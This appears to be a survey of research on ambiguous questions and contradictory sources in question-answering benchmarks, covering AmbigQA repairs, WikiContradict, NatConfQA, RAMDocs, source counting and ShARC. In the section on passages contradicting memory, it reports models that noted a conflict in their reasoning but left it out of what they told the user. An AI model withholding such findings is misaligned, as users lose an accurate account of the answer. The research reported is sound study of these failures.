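Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence still indicates which of its answers are correct when a question has more than one correct answer. They compared Llama 3 8B's results on questions with one correct answer and questions with several, treating the model as less confident the more widely it spread its probability over possible next words. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer receives more confidence than a wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%.

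| | One answer | Several answers |
|---|---|---|
| MAQA (factual questions) | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| AmbigQA | 78.6% | 76.2% |

Confidence became much less informative on MAQA but hardly changed on AmbigQA. Yang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the model usually chose one reading of an ambiguous question and answered as if it were the only one. If they are right, a model's high confidence is poor evidence that the question was clear.

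### Who decides that a reading is valid

All of these datasets except MAQA depend on someone's judgment of which readings are reasonable. For AmbigQA, Min and colleagues compared the answer lists of two workers who had searched independently and found an F1 of only 60.8. When two of the researchers repeated the validators' task on 50 questions, their F1 with the workers was 89.0. Validators start from others' proposed answers, so people seem to agree fairly well on whether a proposed answer is acceptable but much less on which answers to propose.

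For ASQA, Stelmakh and colleagues asked people to write paragraphs answering 200 questions without seeing AmbigQA's readings. These paragraphs contained 51.8% of the reference answers, while paragraphs by annotators who had seen the readings contained 98.4%. Either the writers missed readings that users would care about, or AmbigQA lists readings that few people would consider. Human judges still preferred the writers' paragraphs to the systems' output by a wide margin, so the missing readings cannot have bothered them much.

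ASQA's annotators doubted the readings of 474 (7%) of the 6,790 questions they received. Stelmakh and colleagues removed all 474, while noting that the annotators may have misunderstood some of them. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) drops every AmbigQA question whose annotators disagreed about whether it was ambiguous, and keeps 1,660 questions after balancing the ambiguous and unambiguous classes. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the borderline cases, where a system's judgment matters most.

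Missing answers are harder to find than doubtful ones. Min and colleagues checked their lists against the original answers from *Natural Questions*, which were absent from 29.4% of the development lists. In a sample of 50 such cases, most of the differences were harmless, such as "Gerald Scarfe" for "Gerald Anthony Scarfe", or came from errors in the original answers, but 8% of the new lists lacked an acceptable answer. This check only detects a missing answer when there is another answer to compare with, so it probably underestimates how many are missing.

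*CondAmbigQA* (2025) links each reading of a question to evidence by instructing models to state the conditions under which an answer holds separately from the answer, and to cite the text fragments that support each. People can then check whether the text supports a reading, but not whether anyone asking the question would have meant it.

### Repairing AmbigQA

In *What Is a Clarification?* (October 2026), Tang, Tomov and colleagues published AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 questions with more reliable readings. They took 96 from AmbigQA and wrote four to cover other kinds of ambiguity. A valid rewrite of a question had to have exactly one answer, which also had to be correct for the original question. Rewrites with the same answer counted as one.

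Checking by hand, they found several kinds of fault.

| Fault | Question | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A rewrite still had several answers | Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? | Three women had shared one rewrite, and each now has her own |
| The original wording did not support a reading | When did "The Haves and the Have Nots" start? | Removed the dates of three episodes, but kept the TV series and the stage play |
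| Several rewrites had the same answer | Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Merged six rewrites into two, for the writer and the singer |
| An answer was wrong | When was the first "Texas Chainsaw Massacre" movie made? | Changed the date of filming from July 1974 to July–August 1973 |

They also added missing readings. Because they chose questions that could be made reliable, the set does not show how common these faults are in AmbigQA as a whole. They do not guarantee that their own lists are complete.

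Tang and colleagues left out questions that were labeled ambiguous but had only one answer as worded. One was "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which AmbigQA had rewritten separately for 2014, 2016 and 2017. Another asked for two facts, when and where the Winter Olympics began, but had only one meaning.

These exclusions change AmbigQA's definition of ambiguity more than they correct the dataset. Min and colleagues had told workers to rewrite time-dependent questions for up to three recent events, and they counted double questions as a type of ambiguity. These two types made up 13% and 3% of their sample. The share of ambiguous questions might therefore fall below half under the narrower definition, even if nobody made a mistake. The narrower definition fits "latest" better, since somebody who asks for the latest version wants only one. But a question such as "When does the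 new family guy season come out?" is less clear, because "new" could refer to the current season or the next.

### Ambiguity relative to a model

Tang and colleagues also argue that the right response to an ambiguous question depends on which answers the model has learned. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Tang and colleagues call the number of correct answers the question's world ambiguity, which is the same for every model. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model has learned. They argue that a model should abstain if it has learned none of the answers, answer if it has learned one, and ask which reading the user means if it has learned two or more.

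One study measured what a model knows by asking it each reference rewrite of an ambiguous question ten times and counting the answer as known if at least nine responses gave it. The study then tested whether the model could produce the same set of known answers from the ambiguous question alone. The simplest method asks the model once for a list of all plausible answers.

Their own method, CircleClar, collects six such lists and checks each candidate answer by having the model write a clarified question for it. For "Scarlett Johansson", the clarified question might specify the 2016 film. The model then answers each clarified question ten times, and the candidate stays on the list only if the model gives it at least six times, which is less likely for an invented candidate.

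The table gives precision and recall, measured against the answers each model knows.

| Model | AmbigQA, one list | AmbigQA, CircleClar | AmbigQA-HQ, one list | AmbigQA-HQ, CircleClar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 22.5 / 78.8 | 48.4 / 74.7 | 39.9 / 80.0 | 72.8 / 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.1 / 74.8 | 50.7 / 71.1 | 60.3 / 74.6 | 81.9 / 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9 / 61.1 | 58.2 / 61.2 | 79.2 / 68.6 | 80.9 / 67.6 |

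With a single list, GPT-5.5's precision was 24 points higher on the repaired questions than on AmbigQA. Tang and colleagues attribute such differences to errors in the original annotations. These errors probably explain much of the gap, but the two sets contain different questions, and the repaired ones may also be easier.

The check greatly reduced wrong answers from the smaller models but made little difference to GPT-5.5, whose main problem was omitting answers. Even when instructed to give every plausible answer, it left out almost a third of those it could produce.

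The idea of model ambiguity is useful for diagnosis, because it distinguishes a model that doesn't know the second film from one that knows it but doesn't mention it. It is less convincing as a rule for how to respond. If a model knows only Johansson's role and answers "Scarlett Johansson", a user thinking of the 1967 film gets a wrong answer with no warning. Naming the film would avoid this, even if the model didn't know about the other one. A model may also know that both films exist without knowing who voiced the snake in one of them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model recognizes but cannot answer.

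### Models that choose a reading without saying so

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) also found that models often recognize more readings of a question than they mention. It tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but many also labeled clear questions ambiguous. When the models were simply asked the question, over 95% of responses typically contained an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made these requests even rarer.

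These figures do not measure how often the models ignored the ambiguity. Su and Cardie sorted responses by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question, so a response that gave both release dates of the Harry Potter film would count as an answer.

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) measures the omission more directly. The models had to turn questions about a database into queries in SQL, a language for retrieving data. When a model missed a reading of an ambiguous question, the researchers asked it an unambiguous version with that reading. The models could handle 49% to 66% of the readings they had missed. Even when a model got every unambiguous version of a question right, it returned all the readings of the ambiguous one only 12% to 28% of the time.

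Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, had models answer AmbigQA questions from a simulated user who had one reading in mind and corrected wrong assumptions. They ran one conversation for each reading, or 3,649 conversations about 1,142 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.5% of the conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question, and GPT-5.4 completed 31.8%. A model that always picked the same reading of each question and never asked would score about the same, 31.3%, because it would match the user in 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations.

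### Training models to state their readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list the possible readings of a question in a single response, with an answer for each. If someone asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. The user can choose the intended reading without another exchange.

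The training data contain the correct answers but no descriptions of the readings. The model Qwen3 4B writes 16 responses to each question, and a program matches the answers in each response with the correct ones. The reward is recall for ambiguous questions, which encourages the model to find every answer, and precision for clear questions, which should discourage it from inventing alternatives. About three quarters of the training examples were ambiguous.

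The table compares this training with instructions alone and with ordinary fine-tuning. "Complete" is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every reference answer. Ambrosia is a collection of ambiguous database questions.

| Dataset | Method | Ambiguous: recall / precision | Complete | Clear: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Instructions, Qwen3 4B | 62.3 / 42.7 | 45.5% | 77.7 / 40.6 |
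| Abg-CoQA | Instructions, Qwen3 235B | 63.1 / 47.0 | 45.5% | 80.8 / 42.1 |
| Abg-CoQA | Fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B | 48.1 / 70.3 | 20.3% | 77.6 / 70.6 |
| Abg-CoQA | Reward training, Qwen3 4B | 78.1 / 53.5 | 61.0% | 90.9 / 40.7 |
| Ambrosia | Instructions, Qwen3 4B | 22.5 / 30.8 | 3.8% | 22.0 / 18.8 |
| Ambrosia | Instructions, Qwen3 235B | 46.2 / 48.9 | 18.3% | 74.1 / 57.8 |
| Ambrosia | Fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B | 68.5 / 75.6 | 58.8% | 77.7 / 74.7 |
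| Ambrosia | Reward training, Qwen3 4B | 82.4 / 77.5 | 74.1% | 88.7 / 74.7 |

The training helped the model find more readings, and it did better at this than a model of the same family almost 60 times its size. The skill also carried over to AmbiQT, a different set of database questions, where the model found all the answers to 49.1% of questions, compared with 9.1% for the fine-tuned model and 38.2% for the larger model given only instructions.

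On clear questions in Abg-CoQA, however, precision stayed at about 41% even though the model was rewarded for precision. Recall was 90.9%, so the model gave roughly two answers to a question that had one. Some of the gain in recall may therefore come from hedging. Precision was much better on Ambrosia, where a program could run each query and check the result exactly. On Abg-CoQA, the reward depended on overlapping words, so a wrong answer could earn partial credit.

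Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving extra readings is better than silently choosing the wrong one. That is reasonable when a mistake would do serious harm and the list is short. But if a system finds two readings in every question, its users may stop paying attention to them. The harm done by needless alternatives, like that done by needless abstention, depends on how many of the questions people ask are clear.

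A list of readings is useful only if each reading explains its answer. Three people checked 172 pairs of readings and answers from the trained model's output, and judged the reading compatible with its answer about 90% of the time on Abg-CoQA and 92% on Ambrosia. A pair could count as compatible even if the answer was wrong, because a stated reading can still help a user notice the error. Some failures on Abg-CoQA were uninformative: the model sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as a reading and "Unknown" as its answer, which it had learned from training examples where "unknown" was correct.

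## Datasets whose sources contradict each other

A question with only one reading can still have several answers if the available passages contradict each other. This often happens when a system searches the web before answering. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that searches return contradictory evidence for a quarter of factual questions, even clearly worded ones.

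### Real and apparent disagreement

Passages contradict each other when they give incompatible answers to the same reading of a question. For example, Wikipedia has included statements that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse and that only two do. At most one of these statements can be right, and the text doesn't show which.

Passages can also seem to disagree because they are about different people or things with the same name. One document gives Michael Jordan's birth year as 1963 and another gives 1956, because the first is about the basketball player and the second is about a professor. Both are correct, and the question "When was Michael Jordan born?" is ambiguous.

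A single passage can also contradict what a language model learned in training, which then acts as a second source. If a passage names Joe Biden as the author of *Dreams from My Father*, a model that has learned that Barack Obama wrote the book has two incompatible answers to choose from.

Researchers can build datasets of conflicting sources by collecting existing contradictions, but this is slow because few texts contain them. Inserting false statements into consistent texts takes less work and lets researchers control the number and kind of contradictions.

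### Contradictions that Wikipedia's editors noticed

Wikipedia's editors put warning tags on articles that contradict themselves or each other. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) used these tags to build the *WikiContradict* benchmark. They list 261 tags and judged 130 of them valid. For each valid tag, they extracted the two contradictory passages, edited them so that each made sense on its own, and wrote at least one question whose answer depends on which passage one reads. This took about 30 minutes per tag and produced 253 instances, each with a question, two passages and two answers.

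In 36% of the instances, the reader must infer the contradiction. In one instance, the first passage gives the number of people who survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*. The second says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people on board died, which implies a different number of survivors, 764.

Hou and colleagues gave each model the question alone, with either one of the passages, with both passages, and with both passages plus an instruction to take conflicting information into account. They graded responses to the two-passage prompts as follows:

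- Correct: the response gives both answers, makes clear that they contradict each other, and favors neither.
- Partially correct: it gives only one answer, or gives both but favors one.
- Incorrect: it gives neither answer, or presents both as possible without mentioning the contradiction.

Two of the researchers judged every response to 48 of the questions. When given one passage, the models were right 83% to 98% of the time. The table gives the share of fully correct responses when the models were given both passages.

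| Model | Both passages | Both passages and the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.3% | 10.4% |

Most of the other responses were partially correct, typically because the model relied on one passage and ignored the other. With 48 questions, GPT-4's improvement is only two more correct responses. Llama 3 improved much more, but mainly on explicit contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. Its score on contradictions that require reasoning rose from 5.9% to 17.6%.

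The models were better at detecting a contradiction when asked about it directly. GPT-4 found it and gave a reasonable explanation in about 88% of cases. But when Hou and colleagues edited the passages to remove the contradiction, GPT-4 called the edited passages consistent in only 44% of cases and invented a conflict in the rest. The two rates average 66%, compared with 50% for a model that always reports a contradiction. Much of GPT-4's apparent skill was therefore a tendency to report a contradiction whenever the prompt mentioned one.

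Hou and colleagues also had Llama 3 70B grade responses to all 253 questions. Mistral 7B scored highest, with 50.6%, and GPT-4 scored 15.0%. Mistral's lead is doubtful, because on the 48 hand-graded questions Llama 3 had given it 39.6%, compared with 20.8% from human graders. Mistral often gave both answers and then explained why one was wrong, and Llama 3 marked these responses as correct.

### Conflicts among several passages

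A system could do well on WikiContradict by reporting a contradiction every time, since every pair of passages has one. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) introduced NatConfQA, which also has questions with no conflict and questions where only some answers conflict. The dataset builds on two fact-checking datasets, on climate and health, in which people had already linked claims to evidence for and against them.

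Two annotators confirmed that the evidence conflicted, wrote questions about it, listed the answers, and labeled each pair of answers as conflicting or not. For example, 0.45°C and 0.8°C are conflicting answers to how much warming greenhouse gases have caused, while "dogs", "cats" and "ferrets" are compatible answers to which pets can test positive for the virus that causes COVID-19.

The dataset has 269 items with conflicting answers and 408 without, and averages about 5.5 passages per item. A third person checked 40 items and agreed with 93% of the answers and 92% of the conflict labels. Some labels depend on how the annotators interpreted the question. The question about warming, for instance, doesn't specify a period, so two estimates for different periods could both be right.

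To score a response, OpenAI's o4-mini splits it into separate answers and identifies which pairs the response presents as conflicting. Answers and conflicts each get a recall score and a precision score. Recall is measured against the annotators' lists but precision against the passages, so a valid answer that the annotators missed does not count as wrong, unlike in AmbigQA.

The table shows recall on the items with conflicts. The last four systems are reasoning models.

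| Model | Answers found | Conflicts reported | Conflicts reported when told to look for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 37.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.8% | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 55.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.6% | 46.0% | 70.7% |
| o3 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 61.8% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0% | 50.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.0% | 50.3% | 59.3% |

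Without the instruction, precision for conflicts was above 80% for every model, so the models left out real conflicts much more often than they reported false ones. The instruction helped least on questions where only some of the answers conflict. Average recall rose from 46.0% to 53.3% on these questions, compared with 54.5% to 71.3% on yes/no questions. The instruction also lowered the F1 for answers by up to 5.5 points on items without a conflict.

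Nachshoni and colleagues examined 160 responses to see what models did instead of reporting a conflict. Half of the responses contained an error. In 42% of the responses with errors, the model gave just one of the conflicting answers. In 17%, it merged the answers into a vaguer one, for example by averaging two numbers, and in 13% it made up information that reconciled them. It avoided the question in only 5%.

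### Valid answers mixed with false ones

AmbigDocs contains questions about names that several people or things share, such as Michael Jordan. All its documents are meant to be true, so a system should give every answer it finds. When the documents include an inserted falsehood, the system should leave out the false answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset that tests both abilities at once.

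RAMDocs contains 500 questions from AmbigDocs, each with one to three valid answers. One to three documents support each valid answer. Up to two more documents replace the correct name or number with a wrong one, and up to two others are irrelevant or of poor quality. A question has 5.5 documents on average. One question asks for Michael Jordan's year of birth. The right response is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, but a false document gives the player's year of birth as 1998. A response is correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one.

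Wang, Prasad and colleagues also propose a method in which several copies of a language model, called agents, debate the answer.

1. Each agent reads one document and answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. The agents read this summary and either keep or revise their own answers.
4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, or until no agent changes its answer.

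Each document has its own agent, so an answer that appears in only one document is less likely to be missed. The table compares the debate with putting all the documents into a single prompt.

| Model | AmbigDocs, single prompt | AmbigDocs, debate | RAMDocs, single prompt | RAMDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
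| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The debate also raised accuracy by 16 to 19 points on FaithEval, a dataset with inserted falsehoods but only one correct answer per question. It gained only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs, so the method handles ambiguity and false documents much better when they occur separately than when they occur together.

One reason may be that the agents often have little evidence to argue from. An agent that has read only the false document has no evidence against 1998. The agents learn from the debate that 1998 and 1963 conflict, but to choose between them they must already know the fact, count the documents on each side, or find a clue in the text, such as a career that began before 1998.

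### How researchers check inserted conflicts

When a language model writes the false statements for a dataset, some do not turn out as intended. For *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o inserted conflicts into documents for questions from *Natural Questions*. People checked 100 of the 500 resulting samples and found 91 were as intended, which suggests that about 45 of the 500 are faulty. The researchers warn that the insertions may also have left telltale patterns, and they base their main conclusions on other datasets.

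Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, checked the items in their dataset, ContextConflict, more thoroughly where errors were more likely. About 30% of its 5,781 items contain added text or dates, some written by GPT-5. Two people relabeled every item where an addition could change the correct answer. They checked a 30% sample of the items where that was unlikely, and a 10% sample of the items taken unchanged from other datasets. None of the answers marked as correct came from GPT-5.

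Human labels contain errors too. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues combined several existing datasets, some with natural conflicts and some with inserted ones, into ConflictBench, a benchmark of 2,293 claims. They then built a program to detect whether a set of documents conflicts over a claim, and its output matched the labels 93.5% of the time. They inspected 50 of the mismatches and traced 28 to labels that were outdated or wrong. If that sample is typical, nearly 4% of the benchmark's labels are faulty, not counting any faulty labels that the program matched.

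A model may also recognize a falsehood because it remembers the true fact, and the test then measures its memory instead of how it compares documents. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking about invented company facts, such as how much Lee's Market reduced its food waste in the second quarter of 2024. One document has the correct figure, 8%, and others have a false figure, an outdated figure or no answer.

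The three models tested, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, got every question wrong without the documents, as intended. They answered 11% to 18% of the questions correctly with five documents and 7% to 11% with ten. These scores are hard to interpret because the checks on the dataset don't establish that a careful reader could identify the right document. A language model checked that each false figure was plausible and different from the correct one, and the researchers corrected failures by hand. The only signs of a false document are slightly tentative phrases, and the only sign of an outdated one is its date.

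Inserted conflicts are well suited to testing what makes a system fail, because the correct answer is known and researchers can change one thing at a time. The failure rate depends heavily on how the false text is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies of passages that contradicted a model's memory. In one, researchers only swapped a name in the passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, the false passage was fluent and written for the purpose, and models followed it 96% of the time.

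Natural conflicts are better evidence than constructed ones of how systems cope with the contradictions people produce. However, they often have no agreed correct answer, so they can test whether a system reports a conflict but not whether it resolves it correctly. The conflicts in WikiContradict also aren't a random sample, because the dataset includes only contradictions that an editor noticed.

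### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They chose 86 advanced questions in psychology, economics and health that each model answered correctly at least 80% of the time on its own. A language model then wrote documents that argued for a wrong answer.

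In a multiple-choice test on these questions and two older datasets, the models usually chose the document's answer, except on FaithEval, whose false statements are easier to recognize. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often, and models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user.

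In a second test, the models had to use the documents for realistic tasks, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to notice. The models themselves rated the documents' plausibility, so experts might have ranked them differently.

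Benchmarks differ on whether a model should follow the document. In WikiContradict's prompts with one passage, the model was supposed to answer from the passage, and GPT-4 lost points for relying on what it already knew. Luo and colleagues treat relying on memory as correct. A response that gives the document's answer and adds that it contradicts established knowledge would be useful in both situations, but multiple-choice scoring counts only the chosen letter.

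### What each scoring rule rewards

The benchmarks also differ in what they count as the best response when two passages conflict. Suppose one web page gives 17 as the minimum age for a driving license and another gives 18. The table shows how five possible responses would score under three of the scoring rules. The RAMDocs scores are for the case where 17 is correct and somebody inserted 18.

| Response | WikiContradict | NatConfQA, answers found / conflicts reported | RAMDocs |
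|---|---|---|---|
| "17" | Partially correct | 50% / 0% | Correct |
| "17 or 18" | Incorrect | 100% / 0% | Wrong |
| "The pages disagree: one gives 17, the other 18" | Correct | 100% / 100% | Wrong |
| "One page gives 18, but the official one gives 17, which is more likely" | Partially correct | 100% / 100% | Wrong if the mention of 18 counts as an answer |
| "I don't know" | Incorrect | 0% / 0% | Wrong |

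No response gets full credit on all three datasets. WikiContradict treats its passages as equally trustworthy and requires neutrality, whereas RAMDocs includes documents known to be false and requires a system to leave them out. A system that sees only the two pages can't tell whether they are equally trustworthy or one is false. If it has a reason to trust one page more, the fourth response seems the most useful, because the reader learns both the likely answer and that there is a dispute. Only NatConfQA clearly gives that response full credit. Abstaining earns nothing on any of the three, although SQuAD 2.0 rewards it whenever the passage has no answer.

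Other researchers make the required response depend on the kind of conflict. The system in *ConflictRAG* first classifies the conflict. If the documents make contradictory factual claims, it picks the most credible source. If they date from different times, such as a 2010 guideline of 400 units of vitamin D and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800, it prefers the newer one and mentions the change. If they express different opinions, it reports them all. When the researchers removed the classification step and treated every conflict as factual, the share of correct responses on the dataset they constructed fell from 71.4% to 63.5%.

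Yang, Liu and colleagues divide ContextConflict in a similar way. When a conflict comes from a false statement, an outdated statement or faulty reasoning, a system has to find the single correct answer.

| Model | False statements | Outdated statements | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 68.0% | 43.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54.6% | 61.9% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 65.7% | 42.4% |

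For differences of opinion, differences in level of detail, and different things with the same name, the metric is instead how evenly a response draws on the passages. This metric agrees with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. However, a response could draw evenly on two passages without telling the reader that they disagree.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues check every claim in a response against every document. Their main score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts, so lower is better. For example, the claim that everyone should get vaccinated counts against a response if some documents list medical exceptions. Mentioning the exceptions in the claim avoids this, because all the documents then support at least part of it. On 100 contested questions, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.51, and instructions to give a balanced answer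 lowered this only to 0.50. A response that avoids every disputed claim gets a perfect 0, even if it tells the reader nothing.

### Whether to count sources

When nothing marks one passage as more reliable, an obvious rule is to follow the majority. This works if the sources are about equally reliable and make their errors independently. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely at first, and each source is right 65% of the time. If n more sources support one answer than the other, the odds in its favor are

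(0.65 / 0.35)^n

The odds are 1.86 to 1 (a probability of 65%) with one source and 6.4 to 1 (86%) with three independent sources that agree.

If two of the three pages copied the third, the probability stays at 65%, because a copy adds no evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, analyzed the intermediate case, where several reports draw on the same source but can also introduce their own errors. In the table, dependence is the correlation between one report being right and another being right. The last column is calculated from their figures and the formula above.

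| Dependence | Independent reports that three agreeing reports are worth | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

When the errors in numerical estimates follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, k reports provide as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports provide as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more reports can never raise that figure above 2.

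A majority can therefore be wrong for predictable reasons. If three pages with a dependence of 0.3 give the minimum age as 18 and two independent pages give 17, the majority counts as 1.7 reports and the minority as 2, so 17 is more likely. A single source that is right 95% of the time, with odds of 19 to 1 in its favor, also outweighs three independent sources that are each right 65% of the time. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) describes a case in which a majority vote followed three biased sources, while methods that had learned how reliable each source was found the right answer. The researchers picked the case to illustrate such differences, so it doesn't show how common they are.

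Counting also fails when a question is ambiguous, because the most famous Michael Jordan will usually have the most documents. Wang, Prasad and colleagues tested this with questions that had two valid answers. When they kept one supporting document for one answer and raised the number for the other from one to three, accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%. In a separate test, each of two valid answers had one document, and adding up to three false documents reduced accuracy by 46%. The debate method also lost accuracy as the number of false documents increased, but it remained more accurate.

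Language models take account of who makes a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory claims about fictional people and things, each attributed to a fictional source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference, although repetition adds no evidence. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

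Models respond very differently to being told how reliable a source is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source in each prompt and told them how often that source was right. When the stated figure rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Gemma followed the source rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6% and Qwen3-32B's stayed above 25% throughout. GPT-5.4 may have ignored the source because it could already answer the questions, but Qwen's results suggest that it followed unreliable sources as readily as reliable ones.

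Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source only once, a common remedy for repetition, can make good answers worse. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probabilities almost perfectly without the instruction. With it, they followed the rule in all 744 cases, and their estimates were typically off by about 21 percentage points because they discarded useful evidence. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

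Neither rule is safe unless the system can tell where the pages' information came from, which web pages often don't state. In *ConflictRAG*, removing agreement among documents from the criteria for choosing a source reduced accuracy by only 2.1%, and authority and date were the most informative criteria. If a system can't tell whether the pages supporting one answer are independent, their number is a weak reason to leave out the other answer.

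## ShARC and tests in which the system may ask a question back

When a question leaves out a fact about the user, the system can ask for it. The ShARC dataset (Shaping Answers with Rules through Conversation) tests whether systems do this. Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues built it from official rules on matters such as benefits, taxes and traffic, and described it in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (2018).

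Each instance in ShARC gives a system four inputs:

- a question, such as whether the user qualifies for a benefit
- a rule text, which is a short passage from an official document or website
- a scenario, in which the user describes their situation (it may be empty)
- a history of the follow-up questions asked so far, each with a yes or no reply

The system must respond with "yes", "no", "irrelevant" or a follow-up question. "Irrelevant" means the rule text has nothing to do with the question.

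### One question, step by step

In Saeidi and colleagues' main example, a user asks whether they need to keep paying National Insurance, the British social security contribution. According to the rule text, people working abroad keep paying for the first 52 weeks if their employer is outside the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The user's scenario is "I am working for an employer in Canada".

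The rule forms a small decision tree with two conditions. The first is whether the employer is outside the EEA. If it isn't, the answer is no. If it is, the answer is yes when the user has been working abroad for 52 weeks or less, and no otherwise.

| What the system knows | Correct output |
|---|---|
| The question and the rule text | A question about one of the conditions |
| The employer is in Canada | "Have you been working abroad 52 weeks or less?" |
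| The user replied "yes" | Yes |

The system needs background knowledge for the second row, because the rule text doesn't mention that Canada is outside the EEA. If the employer were in France, the system should answer "no" immediately, since the length of the stay could no longer change the result.

This "no" follows only if the rule text lists every reason for paying. Someone who works for a French employer might owe National Insurance under a different rule.

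### How annotators built the dialogues

Saeidi and colleagues divided the writing of each conversation into stages. They expected that one person writing a whole conversation for a rule would answer "yes" too often or concentrate on the first condition.

1. A program split documents from 264 sources, including British, American and Australian government websites, into short rule texts.
2. An annotator wrote a question for each rule text that was on topic but left out information needed to answer it.
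3. Another annotator played the assistant and asked follow-up questions. The replies came from a "virtual user", a program that chose "yes" or "no" at random. The annotator stopped when the rule settled the answer.
4. Other annotators completed the branches that the random replies had missed. If the first person received a "yes" at some point, the next continued from a "no".
5. Annotators saw part of a finished dialogue and wrote a scenario that conveyed the same facts. For example, for the question "Are you the baby's father?" and the reply "no", one wrote "My girlfriend is having a baby by her ex".

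The dialogue leaves out any question that the scenario answers, so a system has to find the answer in the scenario instead of asking. Real requests often include unnecessary details, so annotators also had to work the answer to a question from an unrelated dialogue into the scenario.

Saeidi and colleagues then added negative examples. They paired rule texts with random questions from other documents, such as a rule about motorcycle helmets with a question about Working Tax Credit, and labeled these pairs "irrelevant". They also added scenarios that did not help with the question. In samples of 100, experts found that 8% of the negative questions and 5% of the negative scenarios were faulty. Experts later reviewed the instances in the development and test sets that were most likely to contain errors.

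The 948 rule texts produced 6,058 points at which a system has to respond. Adding 6,637 scenarios and the negative examples, then removing impossible combinations, brought the total to 32,436 instances, split into 21,890 for training, 2,270 for development and 8,276 for testing. Each rule text accounts for an average of 34 instances, so the dataset has far less variety than its size suggests. Annotation was cheap, at about $1,800 based on the stated rates of 11 to 20 cents per item.

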